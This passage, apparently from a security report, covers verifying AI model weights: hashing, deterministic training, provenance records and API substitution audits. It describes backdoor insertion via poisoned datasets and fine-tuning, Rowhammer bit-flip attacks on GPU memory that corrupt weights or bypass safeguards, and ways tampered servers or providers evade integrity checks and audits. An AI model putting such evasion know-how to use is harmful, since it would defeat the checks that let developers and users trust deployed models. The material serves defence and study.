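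2. With ordinary software, an outsider can find out by rebuilding the program from its source code. If the rebuilt program has a different hash, someone may have tampered with the published one.
3. Training is not reproducible in this way. Two runs of the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights.
4. An outsider who repeats the training will therefore get a different hash even if the developer was honest, so a mismatch proves nothing.
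5. A hash therefore cannot show that the weights came from the stated data and code.

The third premise comes from how computers round numbers. A machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends at 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel workers, and the order in which it combines their results can vary from run to run. Each training step starts from the rounded results of the last, so small differences grow. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two runs that differ only in such effects produce meaningfully different models.

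A signed record of a training run can be valid even if the resulting checkpoint is backdoored. Cesarano and Monperrus imagine an attacker who controls a legitimate training cluster and produces a backdoored checkpoint there, while the cluster signs a valid record of the run as usual. They conclude that in-toto and SLSA (a scheme for grading the evidence about how software was built) only move the trust from the file to whoever signs the record.

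The argument holds as long as the third premise is true. Several teams have now made training reproducible, with trade-offs, so Cesarano and Monperrus go too far in calling it "inherently non-reproducible". But an outsider who wants to repeat a run also needs the data, code and computing power, and the developers of the largest models rarely share their data or code.

### Hashing the steps that can be repeated

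Cesarano and Monperrus propose compositional verification, which divides the work into steps and checks each by the best method available. If a step always gives the same output for the same inputs, a checker repeats it and compares hashes. The developer has to attest only to steps whose output can vary, by signing evidence that it followed a stated procedure under controlled conditions.

| Step | Does repeating it give the same bits? | What a checker can do |
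|---|---|---|
| Cleaning and tokenising data | Yes, with the same code, settings and random seeds | Repeat it and compare hashes |
| Training from scratch | Not by default | Examine the signed record |
| Fine-tuning | Not by default | Examine the signed record |
| Averaging several checkpoints into one | Yes, if the order of the arithmetic is fixed | Repeat it and compare hashes |
| Quantisation by simple rounding | Yes | Repeat it and compare hashes |
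| Converting to another file format | Usually | Repeat it and compare hashes |

The method works well for quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits to save space. In MXFP4, a 4-bit format, each block of 32 weights shares a scale, and each weight becomes one of 15 values between −6 and 6. If the scale is 1/32, a weight of 0.10 becomes 3.2 units and rounds to 3. Anyone with the original weights can repeat this and should get an identical file. A mismatch would reveal extra training that an attacker had slipped in before quantisation.

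Other quantisation methods are harder to check. Some run the model on sample text to decide which weights need the most precision, so the checker needs the same text and has to repeat GPU calculations whose results may vary. Others round up or down at random, so the developer has to record how it generated the random numbers. If a developer publishes only the compact version, outsiders can't run the check because they don't have the original weights, though the developer's own staff still can.

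Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model a little further on new data, is much harder to check. Its output varies between runs, as with any training, so it is one of the steps that rely on a signed record. Cesarano and Monperrus describe this group of steps as small and bounded. The steps are few, but they include fine-tuning, which is the easiest way to make a convincing substitute for a model. Adapters reduce the problem somewhat because they leave the base weights frozen. A checker can still compare those weights with their reference hash, and only the adapter depends on the record.

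Two other ideas might cover the remainder. One is to measure how much honest reruns differ and accept any result within that range. However, the changes from a backdoor could easily fall within it, since an attacker can plant one with a handful of training examples. The other is to have the processor attest to the code it ran. Cesarano and Monperrus say that neither approach exists yet at the scale of frontier training.

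### A platform that keeps its own record

If a signed record has to carry this much weight, it matters who writes it. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, built a prototype in which the platform that trains the model writes the record, instead of the engineer who asked for it. Its output is an AI bill of materials, an inventory of everything that went into a model. A job goes through five stages:

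1. An engineer submits a dataset, a starting model and the training settings through an interface that accepts nothing else. Nobody can run their own code or log in to the training machine.
2. A worker machine downloads these files and trains the model inside an isolated container, noting the software environment as it does so.
3. The worker hashes all the inputs and outputs with SHA-256 and lists them in a signed in-toto record.
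4. It writes the bill of materials in CycloneDX, an existing format for software inventories, and signs that too.
5. It uploads everything to storage that only the platform can write to.

A customer can then submit a model file and the record, and the platform reports whether the hashes match. Vandendriessche and colleagues found that this reliably exposed changes to any of the recorded files. The platform can't assess the contents of the files it records, so poisoned data in a valid format gets a valid record.

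Writing the bill of materials took an average of 0.35 to 0.39 seconds per job, which added about 3% to a 13-second training job and less than 0.2% to one of nearly four minutes. The tests varied training time but not file size, so they give little indication of the overhead for large models, which take far longer to hash.

The bigger drawback is that researchers have less freedom. The prototype supports only classification and regression with TensorFlow, a major machine-learning library, and every new method must be vetted before anyone can use it. Researchers at a frontier developer change their training code constantly, so they would find this hard to accept for experiments. The approach seems more practical for the last stages before a release, when the training procedure should have settled.

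The platform signs every record with the same private key. Anyone who steals that key or runs the platform can produce a valid record of training that never happened. Vandendriessche and colleagues recommend keeping keys in dedicated hardware and replacing them regularly. They also suggest that each organisation might eventually hold its own key. That would limit the damage from one theft, but it would let an organisation sign claims about its own training, which a neutral platform is supposed to prevent. Requiring signatures from both the organisation and the platform would avoid this.

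### Storing every step

A more detailed record would let investigators reconstruct the whole training run. Banerjee and Aarne list what a developer might log at every step: the weights before and after the update, the gradients (the calculated direction and size of each change), the optimiser's state, the settings, the error score, the random seeds and the batch of training data. They expect this to create major storage bottlenecks but give no figures.

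We can estimate the log's size using OPEN-1B, a small language model from the company Gensyn. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model has 1.61 billion parameters and trained for 80,957 steps. For each parameter, the weights take 2 bytes and the optimiser's two running averages together take 8. If the gradients take another 2, each step needs 12 bytes per parameter, or about 19 gigabytes. The weights after one update are also the weights before the next, so they need storing only once. The text in each batch adds only about 19 megabytes. Over the whole run, the log would reach about 1.6 petabytes, a thousand times the size of Kimi K3.

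For a model with a trillion parameters, the 14-terabyte checkpoint and 2 terabytes of gradients would total 16 terabytes per step, or 1.6 exabytes over a run of 100,000 steps. If each step took 20 seconds, the storage would also have to write 800 gigabytes per second throughout training.

Almost all of the full log is unnecessary if someone can recompute a step exactly. Gensyn published a checkpoint every 100 steps, about 13 terabytes of weights and optimiser state in total, which is less than 1% of the full log. For the steps in between, a hash of the state is enough, and 81,000 hashes of 32 bytes fit in 2.6 megabytes. Keeping the log this small depends on making training deterministic, which Banerjee and Aarne also name as a promising direction.

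### Making training repeatable

Developers have made quick progress on deterministic training since 2025, mostly for reasons other than security. Engineers want to know whether a sudden jump in the error score came from a bug or from chance, which is hard to tell when the jump disappears on a rerun. By January 2026, *DASH* (2026) was calling deterministic training an increasingly standard practice in industry.

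*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek made a frontier model's calculations repeatable. Normally, many parts of a GPU add their results to one shared total in whatever order they finish. DeepSeek gave each part its own space, then added the results in a fixed order. It also removed several techniques that divide a sum differently depending on how much work arrives at once. DeepSeek reports minimal loss of speed.

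ByteDance found the slowdown from deterministic mode negligible, whereas DASH reports that it can cut throughput by up to 37.9%. The difference probably depends on the model and on how well engineers have tuned the deterministic version. DASH's scheduling makes the backward pass through the attention layers, one of the slowest parts, up to 1.28 times faster than the existing deterministic version.

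Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, adds a difficulty because one program usually generates the attempts and another does the training, and the two can calculate different probabilities for the same text. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) presents a method that makes the probabilities match by adding numbers in the same order however many GPUs share a calculation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes similar work that began at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, in September 2025. The first version got identical answers from a model in 1,000 runs but reduced throughput by about 61.5%. Another team reduced the loss to about 34% and then made reinforcement learning fully reproducible.

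All this helps a developer repeat its own work on its own machines. But an independent checker may have different hardware, and chips from different makers round differently even when they add numbers in the same order. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares the guarantees and overhead of several systems, including Megatron Core, NVIDIA's training software.

| What the checker can change and still get the same bits | System | Reported cost |
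|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Megatron Core | 2% more time |
| The type of hardware | OPEN-1B, by Donaghy and colleagues | 5.2 to 6.8 times the normal running time |
| The type of hardware and how the GPUs divide the work | CertiSum, by Rhyner and colleagues | 11.8% to 60.5% more time on larger inputs |

CertiSum has less overhead because it avoids rounding where it can instead of controlling the order of addition. Multiplying 4-bit numbers gives coarse results, and their sum often fits exactly into the 24 bits of precision that the GPU keeps. If nothing needs rounding, every order gives the same answer. In one test, 99.2% of the results met this condition. The system uses the GPU's normal output where it can prove that the condition holds and does a slower exact calculation elsewhere. Training states for an 8-billion-parameter model stayed identical on AMD and NVIDIA chips, though only for 200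 steps. The method works only with the MXFP4 format.

OPEN-1B is slower but covers a complete run of 400 billion tokens. Gensyn released the data, code and checkpoints, so anyone with an NVIDIA GPU, an ordinary processor or a recent Apple computer can replay a step and compare the result with the published one. During training, the run stopped and restarted several times, and each time the engineers confirmed that the repeated steps produced the same hashes as before.

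When training is deterministic, the state before a step, the data and the code allow only one correct result, which a checker can compute and use as the missing reference value. This contradicts the third premise of Cesarano and Monperrus for any model trained in this way. Replaying the step also detects an intruder's changes to weights in memory, because the altered state will not match the replay.

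Replaying a training run takes a lot of computing. OPEN-1B took 48 GPUs nearly 28 days, equivalent to more than three and a half years on one GPU. Gensyn hopes that many volunteers will each check a few steps. Partial coverage gives little protection, because an attacker may need to interfere only once, for example by swapping in prepared weights near the end. If volunteers replay a random 1% of the steps, they have a 1% chance of checking the step where that happened. A developer that wanted real assurance would have to replay every step, at least doubling its computing bill, or concentrate on the stages where a substitution would do most harm, and fine-tuning is a good candidate because it is short.

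### Datasets that change after approval

Replaying a run also requires the same data. Publishers of very large image collections have often released only a list of web addresses and captions, leaving each user to download the pictures. This avoids storing and redistributing billions of files, many of them under copyright, but it doesn't guarantee that the pictures at those addresses stay the same. If a website's domain name expires, someone else can buy it and serve different pictures from the same addresses. Anyone who downloads the dataset afterwards will train on pictures the curators never approved.

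In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that poisoning web-scale datasets was practical and could cost as little as $60. Cesarano and Monperrus also cite earlier work in which corrupting 0.01% of a dataset was enough to install a backdoor in a model trained on images and captions. In a dataset of five billion image-caption pairs, 0.01% would be 500,000 pairs.

The curators can prevent this by publishing a hash of each picture beside its address. Downloaders then discard any file that doesn't match, so a new owner of the domain can remove pictures but not replace them. The check also rejects files with harmless changes. If a website compresses its pictures more tightly, resizes them or adds a watermark, every hash changes, although a person would see the same picture. These rejections and ordinary dead links shrink the dataset every year. Two teams that download it at different times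 will therefore end up with different subsets, even though every file in both passes the check. A looser comparison that tolerates small visual changes would save more pictures, but it would also let an attacker make small changes.

Developers can avoid the loss by copying the approved files and keeping or distributing the copy. Gensyn could publish its whole training set because it used text from permissively licensed sources. Smaller projects can do much the same. *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation* (2026) records one SHA-256 value covering its training, validation and test data, because the original source had no version number to cite. Developers that cannot publish their data can still keep a private copy and its hashes. Banerjee and Aarne suggest recording the source address and time of each download. These records help an investigator but aren't enough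 to recover or verify a page that has since changed.

Data can also change inside an organisation. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of a supplier that changes how it cleans its data, or an engineer who edits a rule about which records go where. The next dataset differs even though nobody touched the training code. Tools such as DVC and lakeFS deal with this by giving each state of a dataset a permanent reference that a training run can use. Replaying a run exactly also requires a fixed data order. Gensyn derives the order from a single published seed, so changing the number of GPUs doesn't affect it.

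A dataset that matches its hashes may still contain material that nobody should train on. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images and captions. The Observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the collection where feasible, but no software connected the dataset to the models made from it. Records like AIBoMGen's could provide that connection if each one cited the hashes of its inputs, but Vandendriessche and colleagues have not yet built a way to link one record to the next.

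### Storage that refuses to overwrite

Hashes of data and checkpoints are useful only if an attacker can't rewrite them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend write-once storage, which accepts new files but doesn't let anyone change existing ones. Some optical discs physically prevent changes. Other systems rely on the drive's firmware or a storage service to reject changes until a set date, so their protection depends on that software and on who can alter its settings.

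Keeping every checkpoint in write-once storage would be expensive, because nobody could delete the old ones to make room. A trillion-parameter run that saved a 14-terabyte checkpoint every hour for 90 days would accumulate about 30 petabytes. The signed lists of hashes would take only a few hundred megabytes, even if each checkpoint had a thousand shards. It therefore makes sense to keep all the lists in write-once storage, along with the datasets and a few milestone checkpoints. If someone alters one of the other checkpoints, its hashes will no longer match the list, and the developer can go back to the last milestone.

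Write-once storage preserves whatever is written first, so it doesn't protect against a file that someone altered beforehand. An attacker can also leave the approved file alone, write an altered one next to it and change the setting that tells the training program which to load. The program therefore has to get the expected hash from the protected list, and a second person should approve any change to which entry it uses. Banerjee and Aarne add that developers should keep copies in several places and rehash them periodically, because even a tamper-resistant drive can fail or burn.

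### When the hash no longer matches

Fine-tuning or quantising a model gives it a hash unrelated to the original's. If the developer recorded the change, a checker can use the record to trace the model back to the original, but often there is no record. Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*, a free tool released in 2026, uses only the model files to assess whether two models share an origin.

The tool first checks the models' configuration files. If these are inconclusive, it compares the weights in five ways: how the models' internal representations of words are positioned relative to each other, how large those representations are, the values in small layers that fine-tuning barely changes, how the size of the weights varies from layer to layer, and how closely individual weights agree. Individual weights should show almost no agreement between models that started from different random weights,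 even if the models have the same design. The tool combines the results into a score between 0 and 1.

Cisco tested its model-lineage toolkit on 111 pairs of models, about half of them related. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* reports that it classified 96.4% of the pairs correctly with a threshold of 0.70. It recognised every ordinary fine-tuned or quantised copy. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as training a 4-layer model to imitate a 12-layer one. But the published error rates imply that only three of the errors were missed relatives, and Cisco's explanation doesn't cover the fourth, a false match.

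The tool can expose a model whose publisher falsely claims to have trained it from scratch, or help an organisation find everything it has built on a base model that turns out to be compromised. For detecting substitution, it is useful mainly when it finds no relationship between two models. If a supplier delivers what it calls a quantised copy of an approved model and the weights look unrelated, the buyer should refuse it. A high score does not show that the copy is safe, because a model made by fine-tuning a backdoor into the genuine weights is still closely related to the approved one.

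A "Confirmed Match" can be even weaker evidence. According to the documentation for Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*, the tool gives this verdict when the configuration files match closely enough, and leaves the weights out of the final score. Yet Cisco notes that a configuration file can't reveal whether someone copied the weights or trained them independently, and an attacker can easily copy the file. Anyone using the tool to investigate a suspected swap should therefore read the separate weight scores. If the developer claims only to have quantised the model, repeating the quantisation and comparing hashes is a far better test.

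## After the check: weights in memory and models behind a service

A hash describes a file as it was when a program read it. The model may then run for weeks from an unhashed copy in a graphics processor's memory. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. If an attacker changes the weights during this gap, the server runs weights that would have failed the check. Banerjee and Aarne define AI integrity to cover the infrastructure that runs a model as well as its weights and training data, so a change in memory counts as a breach of integrity under their definition even when every file is intact.

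### From the disk to the running model

A simple server might start a model like this:

1. A program reads the weights from the disk, hashes them and finds that the hash matches the reference value.
2. The program reads the file again, this time to load it.
3. It copies the weights into the GPU's memory, sometimes converting them to a more compact number format on the way.
4. The GPU uses that copy for every answer until someone restarts the server.

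An attacker who can write to the disk can swap the file between the first two steps. After the second step the disk no longer matters, and the attacker has to reach the memory instead. Each of the usual remedies covers only part of this sequence:

| Design | What it stops | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the file once, then hashing and loading that same copy | A swap on the disk between the check and the load | Changes in memory after the hash |
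| Read-only storage | Software on the server overwriting the file | The drive or storage service returning different data |
| Checking every block as the kernel reads it, as dm-verity does | Different data from the disk, even if the drive is malicious | Changes after the data reaches the program |
| Hashing the weights once they are in GPU memory | Any change made before that point | Changes while the model runs |
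| Repeating that hash at intervals | Lasting changes while the model runs | A change that the attacker reverses before the next check |

Sentry, the GPU-based system that hashes weights as they load, belongs in the fourth row. Gan and Ghodsi leave changes after loading out of scope, but Sentry can also produce a separate hash for each layer of a model. A server could use these hashes to recheck one layer at a time between requests, without stopping to hash the whole model.

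If the loader converts the weights to another number format, the operator has to repeat the conversion on a trusted machine to get a reference value for these checks. The checks also depend on an uncompromised operating system. With an hourly check, a lasting change would affect answers for half an hour on average before anyone found it.

### How one bit can ruin a model

An attacker can sometimes change weights in memory without permission to write to them. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge that slowly leaks away, so the chip has to refresh every row of cells many times a second. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads one row over and over, which makes the neighbouring rows leak faster, and a bit there may flip before the next refresh. The attacker can therefore flip bits in someone else's data by reading only their own.

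Researchers showed in 2014 that Rowhammer could flip bits in ordinary computer memory, and by 2019 others were simulating its effect on neural networks. In one simulation, a single well-placed bit flip could cut a model's accuracy by up to 99%, and almost half of the weights were vulnerable. Researchers later used bit flips to plant backdoors, and another team bypassed a language model's safeguards with at most 25 flips.

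A single bit flip can do so much damage because of how computers store decimals. A 16-bit weight has one bit for its sign, five for its exponent, which sets its scale, and ten for its digits. The top exponent bit is 0 for any weight between −2 and 2, which includes nearly all weights in a typical model. Changing that bit to 1 normally multiplies the weight by 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, far larger than anything it is added to. Flipping the last of the ten digit bits changes the weight by 0.1% at most.

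Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to flip bits with Rowhammer on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. They spent about 30 hours testing each of four sections of the memory and found eight bits that would flip. They tried four of these flips on five image-recognition models with 16-bit weights. Two hit the top exponent bit of a weight and cut average accuracy from 71% to about 0.1%, roughly what random guessing would achieve. The other two hit mantissa bits, which hold a number's digits, and made almost no difference.

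For the attack to work, the attacker must be able to run programs on the same GPU as the victim. The victim's software must also use a memory manager that immediately reuses freed memory, which lets the attacker get the weights into a vulnerable part of memory. Lin and colleagues tested the attack with the card's error correction switched off. They found no bit flips on an A100, a data-centre GPU, or on an RTX 3080 laptop GPU.

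### From a stray flip to control of the memory

An operator would soon notice a model that answers at random, so GPUHammer is better suited to sabotage than to substitution. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up attack on the same card that gives an intruder much finer control. A GPU keeps tables that translate the addresses a program uses into locations in physical memory. The attacker arranges for one of their own tables to sit on a vulnerable bit, then flips the bit to redirect one of their addresses to another such table. By editing that table, the attacker can read and write all of the GPU's memory.

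An attacker with this access could overwrite another user's weights with values of their choice. In principle, they could replace the entire model after its file had passed every check. They may not need to change the weights at all. In one test, GPUBreach changed a single branching instruction in cuBLAS, the NVIDIA library that does much of a model's arithmetic, while the library was in GPU memory, and accuracy fell from as high as 80% to zero. A checksum of the weights would have matched throughout, so checks on memory have to cover the code as well.

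These early attacks found few usable bits. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found thousands of times more by changing the pattern of reads. GDDR6 chips try to spot rows that a program is hammering and refresh their neighbours early, so attackers mix in reads of decoy rows. Earlier attacks read the decoys as often as the rows that mattered. GPUThor concentrates on the rows that matter and reads each of them up to 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer did. The table includes GDDRHammer, a rival attack from the same period, and all the counts are with error correction off:

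| Attack | GPU | Bit flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |

### What error correction does

NVIDIA's main advice against Rowhammer is to turn on error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores extra bits that let the hardware detect and repair errors. The A6000 appears to keep one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, which is enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. Three flips can look like one, in which case the hardware wrongly flips a fourth bit and continues with corrupted data.

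ECC would have stopped GPUHammer, which caused only single-bit flips. ECC takes up about 6.5% of the A6000's memory and slowed machine-learning tests by 3% to 10%. GPUBreach found two cloud providers renting out such cards with ECC off by default, possibly because of this overhead.

GPUThor flips enough bits that some fall close together. With ECC on, Lin and colleagues hammered four sections of an A6000's memory and caused 94 errors that the hardware detected but couldn't correct, plus one that it silently got wrong. A detected error shuts down everything on the GPU until someone resets it, and Lin and colleagues could cause about one an hour. A crash is much better for integrity than a changed weight, but the GPU takes up to 10 milliseconds to stop, and programs can use the corrupted data in the meantime. On a machine that lacked a common protection for main memory, this was long enough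 for the attacker to take over the host computer. The silent error allowed a takeover even with that protection on. Finding suitable bits took four days, and the attack took less than two minutes.

The largest models usually run on data-centre GPUs with a different type of memory, HBM. Neither GPUHammer nor GPUThor produced flips on the HBM cards tested, but NVIDIA's security notice suggests that several generations may be affected, including the data-centre line Hopper. The best published flip rate on GPUs also rose more than 20,000-fold in little over a year, so the negative results on HBM offer limited reassurance. A developer can remove most of the risk by running only its own programs on the GPUs that hold its weights, though this doesn't stop an insider who can run programs there. Administrators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, but Lin and colleagues found that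 the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

### Checksums that run with the model

Software can also check the weights while the model is running. The simplest way is to add up each group of weights in advance, store the total, and compare it with a new total whenever the model uses that group. Any single bit flip changes the total, but two flips can cancel out. For example, if a group contains the 8-bit weights 20 and −30, flipping the top bit of each turns them into −108 and 98, and their sum is still −10.

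*RADAR* (2021) describes two ways to make this harder to exploit. Each layer has its own secret 16-bit key, which determines which weights the program adds and which it subtracts. If it subtracts the second weight in the example, the total goes from 50 to −206 and the change is obvious. RADAR also builds each group from weights spaced apart, so an attacker who damages neighbouring weights will affect different groups.

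Even with the key, if the program keeps the full total, two changes that would cancel in a plain sum still cancel whenever the key treats both weights alike, which happens half the time. An attacker who needed ten such pairs would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting all of them through. These sums protect well against blind flips but poorly against an intruder who can read the memory. Someone with GPUBreach's access to memory could look for the key there, work out changes that leave the totals correct, or replace the stored totals.

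The extra work is small when a server is busy. The GPU does about two operations per weight to process one token (a word or part of a word), so one more addition per weight increases the arithmetic by half. If the GPU processes 64 tokens together, the same addition increases the arithmetic by less than 1%. The GPU has already fetched the weight, so a well-written program doesn't need to read it again.

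*SANAI* (2026) describes a newer design that places error-correcting data inside the weights, so that a key holder can detect and repair damage. The paper presents the key as light access control and does not claim a cryptographic guarantee. Because the method alters the weights, a developer would have to apply it before hashing and signing the file.

### What a customer can tell from the text

People who use a model through an online interface, or API, see only text and can't inspect the provider's memory or files. The provider may save money by running a smaller or more heavily quantised model than the one users are paying for. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests showing that quality varies among companies serving Kimi K2, with some matching a reference version only 61% to 72% of the time on measures of how the model used software tools.

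Asking the same question twice proves little, because models usually choose each token at random from a list of probabilities. Even with the randomness turned off, rounding differences can change the answer. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a single model gave 80 different answers to the same question in 1,000 runs. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 questions to several services and to their own copies of the models, and the answers never matched exactly.

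Auditors therefore compare answers statistically. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect one set of answers from the service and another from a trusted copy of the model. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, they count the positions where the tokens agree:

distance = agreement within the service's answers + agreement within the reference answers − 2 × agreement between the two sets

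Suppose two answers from the same source agree in 12 positions on average, but an answer from the service and one from the reference copy agree in only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both sources run the same model, the distance should be close to zero. To check whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle all the answers into two random sets many times and count how often the distance is at least 6. The test flags the service if this happens in less than 5% of the shuffles.

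With 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each, the test had a median power (the share of altered models it flags) of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models. It detected nearly every swap for a different model, although its power was only about 75% for some pairs within Meta's Llama family. It was weak at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models, at less than $1 each, and flagged 11. At a 5% false-alarm rate, chance would explain only one or two of these flags. A flag means that the answers differ from the reference, but the cause might be an unusual setting or a bug.

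*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models. The test flagged one provider's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 on both mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, a pass should not be treated as proof that a service provides the model it claims to, since the test covers only the sampled answers.

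### When the provider cheats selectively

Cai and colleagues found the same test much less effective. Its power stayed below 20% against 8-bit versions of smaller models, although Gao and colleagues' median also covers 4-bit models and watermarks, which are probably easier to detect. For larger models, the test did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantised version. Other methods did worse. Programs trained to recognise a model by its style could not tell quantised models from the originals; their accuracy was about 49% to 52%. Asking the model its name didn't help, because quantised models give the same name as the originals and the provider can change the answer with an instruction.

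A provider can also detect known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Auditors can avoid this by using ordinary-looking prompts. They can get stronger evidence if the service reports the probability of each token, but many services report only a few of these probabilities or none.

Mixing in a few cheap answers is hard to detect partly because honest providers also differ from one another. They choose their own settings for randomness, penalise repetition to different degrees and add their own instructions. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to separate the two effects. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and measures how surprising each answer is to it:

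score = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ usual variation

If an answer's total surprise should be 45, give or take 5, but is 62, the answer scores 3.4. The auditor then adjusts the assumed randomness setting until the scores balance around zero, to remove any shift that affects all the answers alike. Answers from another model should still stand out, so the auditor counts the answers that score above 3. The limit comes from running the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings.

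An audit takes 200 requests, costs less than 16 cents in API charges and needs two to eight minutes on one GPU. On 26 apparently honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When 10% of the answers came from another model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Mei and colleagues also tried Gao and colleagues' test in some settings, adjusted to allow for the same range of honest behaviour, and it detected nothing.

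API-TAIL does worst when the substitute is a close relative of the claimed model. In one setting, it flags a service only if at least 8 of the 200 answers stand out. At 10% substitution, about 20 answers come from the other model, so around 40% of them have to stand out. Answers from the previous release of the same model often don't. The test detected that swap only 33% of the time on short answers from one provider. On longer answers from the developer's own platform, it detected the swap at most 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the answers were substitutes and the auditor sent 400 requests. On short answers, it also passed services using 4-bit weights. Outsiders can't use the method when the weights are secret, because the auditor has to run the claimed model.

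### Repeating the calculation

Developers checking their own servers, and customers whose provider cooperates, can get much better evidence. A trusted machine with the approved weights can rerun a sample of past requests and compare the results. This checks the model that was in use when the requests were answered, so it can expose a swap in memory after the file passed its check. Rerunning a request also takes less computing than answering it, because the verifier already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens at once. Karvonen and colleagues say this is often three to five times faster than generating them. Rerunning 1% of requests would therefore add about 0.2% to 0.3% to the computing bill.

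The comparison has to allow for rounding. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider keeps a compact record of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates on the way to an answer. For every 32 tokens, the record holds the 128 largest activations from the final layer, because rounding affects large values least. Each set takes 258 bytes, compared with about 262,000 for all the final-layer activations of an 8-billion-parameter model. In its tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms, even when the verifier used a different type of GPU. Karvonen and colleagues report that its single threshold fails to detect smaller changes such as quantisation. A threshold loose enough for every honest combination of model and hardware may well be too loose to detect a careful substitution.

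Karvonen and colleagues offer a more sensitive version, Activation-DiFR, which compresses the activations by a random projection. It separates 4-bit models from genuine ones almost perfectly with only two tokens. But a verifier can't tell from any record of activations where the text came from. A provider could write an answer with any model, run the approved model over the finished text, and save the activations from that run, which would match perfectly. The extra run removes much of the saving for a provider that wants to cut costs, but it wouldn't deter a saboteur who doesn't care about the computing bill.

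Their other method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of words as well. Many systems choose a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. If the provider and verifier start from the same random seed, they add the same numbers:

| Candidate | Approved model's score | Shared random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 5.0 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| dog | 4.6 | 0.9 | 5.5 |
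| fox | 2.0 | −0.4 | 1.6 |

The answer should contain "dog". If it contains "cat", the verifier records a discrepancy of 0.3, the difference between the two totals. When the provider is honest, rounding causes occasional small discrepancies, but more than 98% of tokens match exactly. A substituted model causes more discrepancies, and larger ones. Within 300 tokens, Token-DiFR distinguished 4-bit models from genuine ones almost perfectly.

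The result depends on how much variation between honest runs the verifier has to accept. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled two types of GPU for one model, a slight increase in the randomness setting became hard to distinguish from hardware differences. By the same reasoning, light fine-tuning could go unnoticed if it changes the scores less than a change of GPU. A developer that checks its own servers can reduce this variation by using the same hardware and software for both runs. With the deterministic methods now available, it could require an exact match.

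In theory, a provider could avoid the rounding problem by supplying a cryptographic proof that it ran the right calculation, but this still takes too long to be practical. One system takes 986 seconds to prove a single step of a 13-billion-parameter model, so a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days to prove and another 18 days to verify.

### Substitution on rare requests

Most of these tests assume a provider that substitutes a cheaper model often enough to save money, but an attacker may need to change only a few answers. For example, a compromised server could run the genuine model for everyone except one government department, or switch to a doctored adapter when a request contains a certain phrase. If this affects one request in a million, an audit of 200 ordinary requests has a 0.02% chance of including an affected one, and no statistical test can detect the change without one.

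Rerunning logged requests gives better odds of detection because the sample comes from real traffic. If the verifier reruns 1% of requests and the attacker changes 100 answers, there is a 63% chance that the sample includes at least one of those answers. Token-DiFR may need only one altered answer of a few hundred tokens to detect the change, provided that the doctored model's scores differ clearly from the approved model's. The method also works only if the attacker can neither predict which requests the verifier will pick nor alter the logs. If the server writes its own logs, an intruder who controls it can record a false prompt or leave the request out.

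## Why software cannot vouch for the machine it runs on

An intruder who controls a server can falsify its logs and the results of its integrity checks. Most of the checks described so far are programs. USBGuard compares descriptors, the OMS library hashes a model's files, and Sentry hashes weights on the GPU. Each program depends on the kernel, and the kernel depends on the firmware that started it.

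The argument against relying on such checks has four steps:

1. A program running on the machine computes the verdict.
2. An attacker who controls the kernel or firmware can change that program, change the data it reads, or replace its answer.
3. Such an attacker can therefore make the machine report a pass, whatever is on its disks.
4. So a pass from that machine is no evidence that such an attacker is absent.

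The second step holds because the kernel fetches the data from disk when a program opens a file of weights. An altered kernel can give the approved file to the checking program and a different file to the program that runs the model. The check will then pass, even if the hash function and the signature are both sound.

Suppose a company has 1,000 servers. An intruder has swapped the weights on ten of them. On another ten, a more capable intruder has swapped the weights and altered the kernel to hide the change. A hash check catches the first ten and passes the other 990, including the ten with altered kernels. Those ten were 1% of all the servers and are slightly more than 1% of the servers that passed, so passing the check is no evidence that a server's kernel is unaltered.

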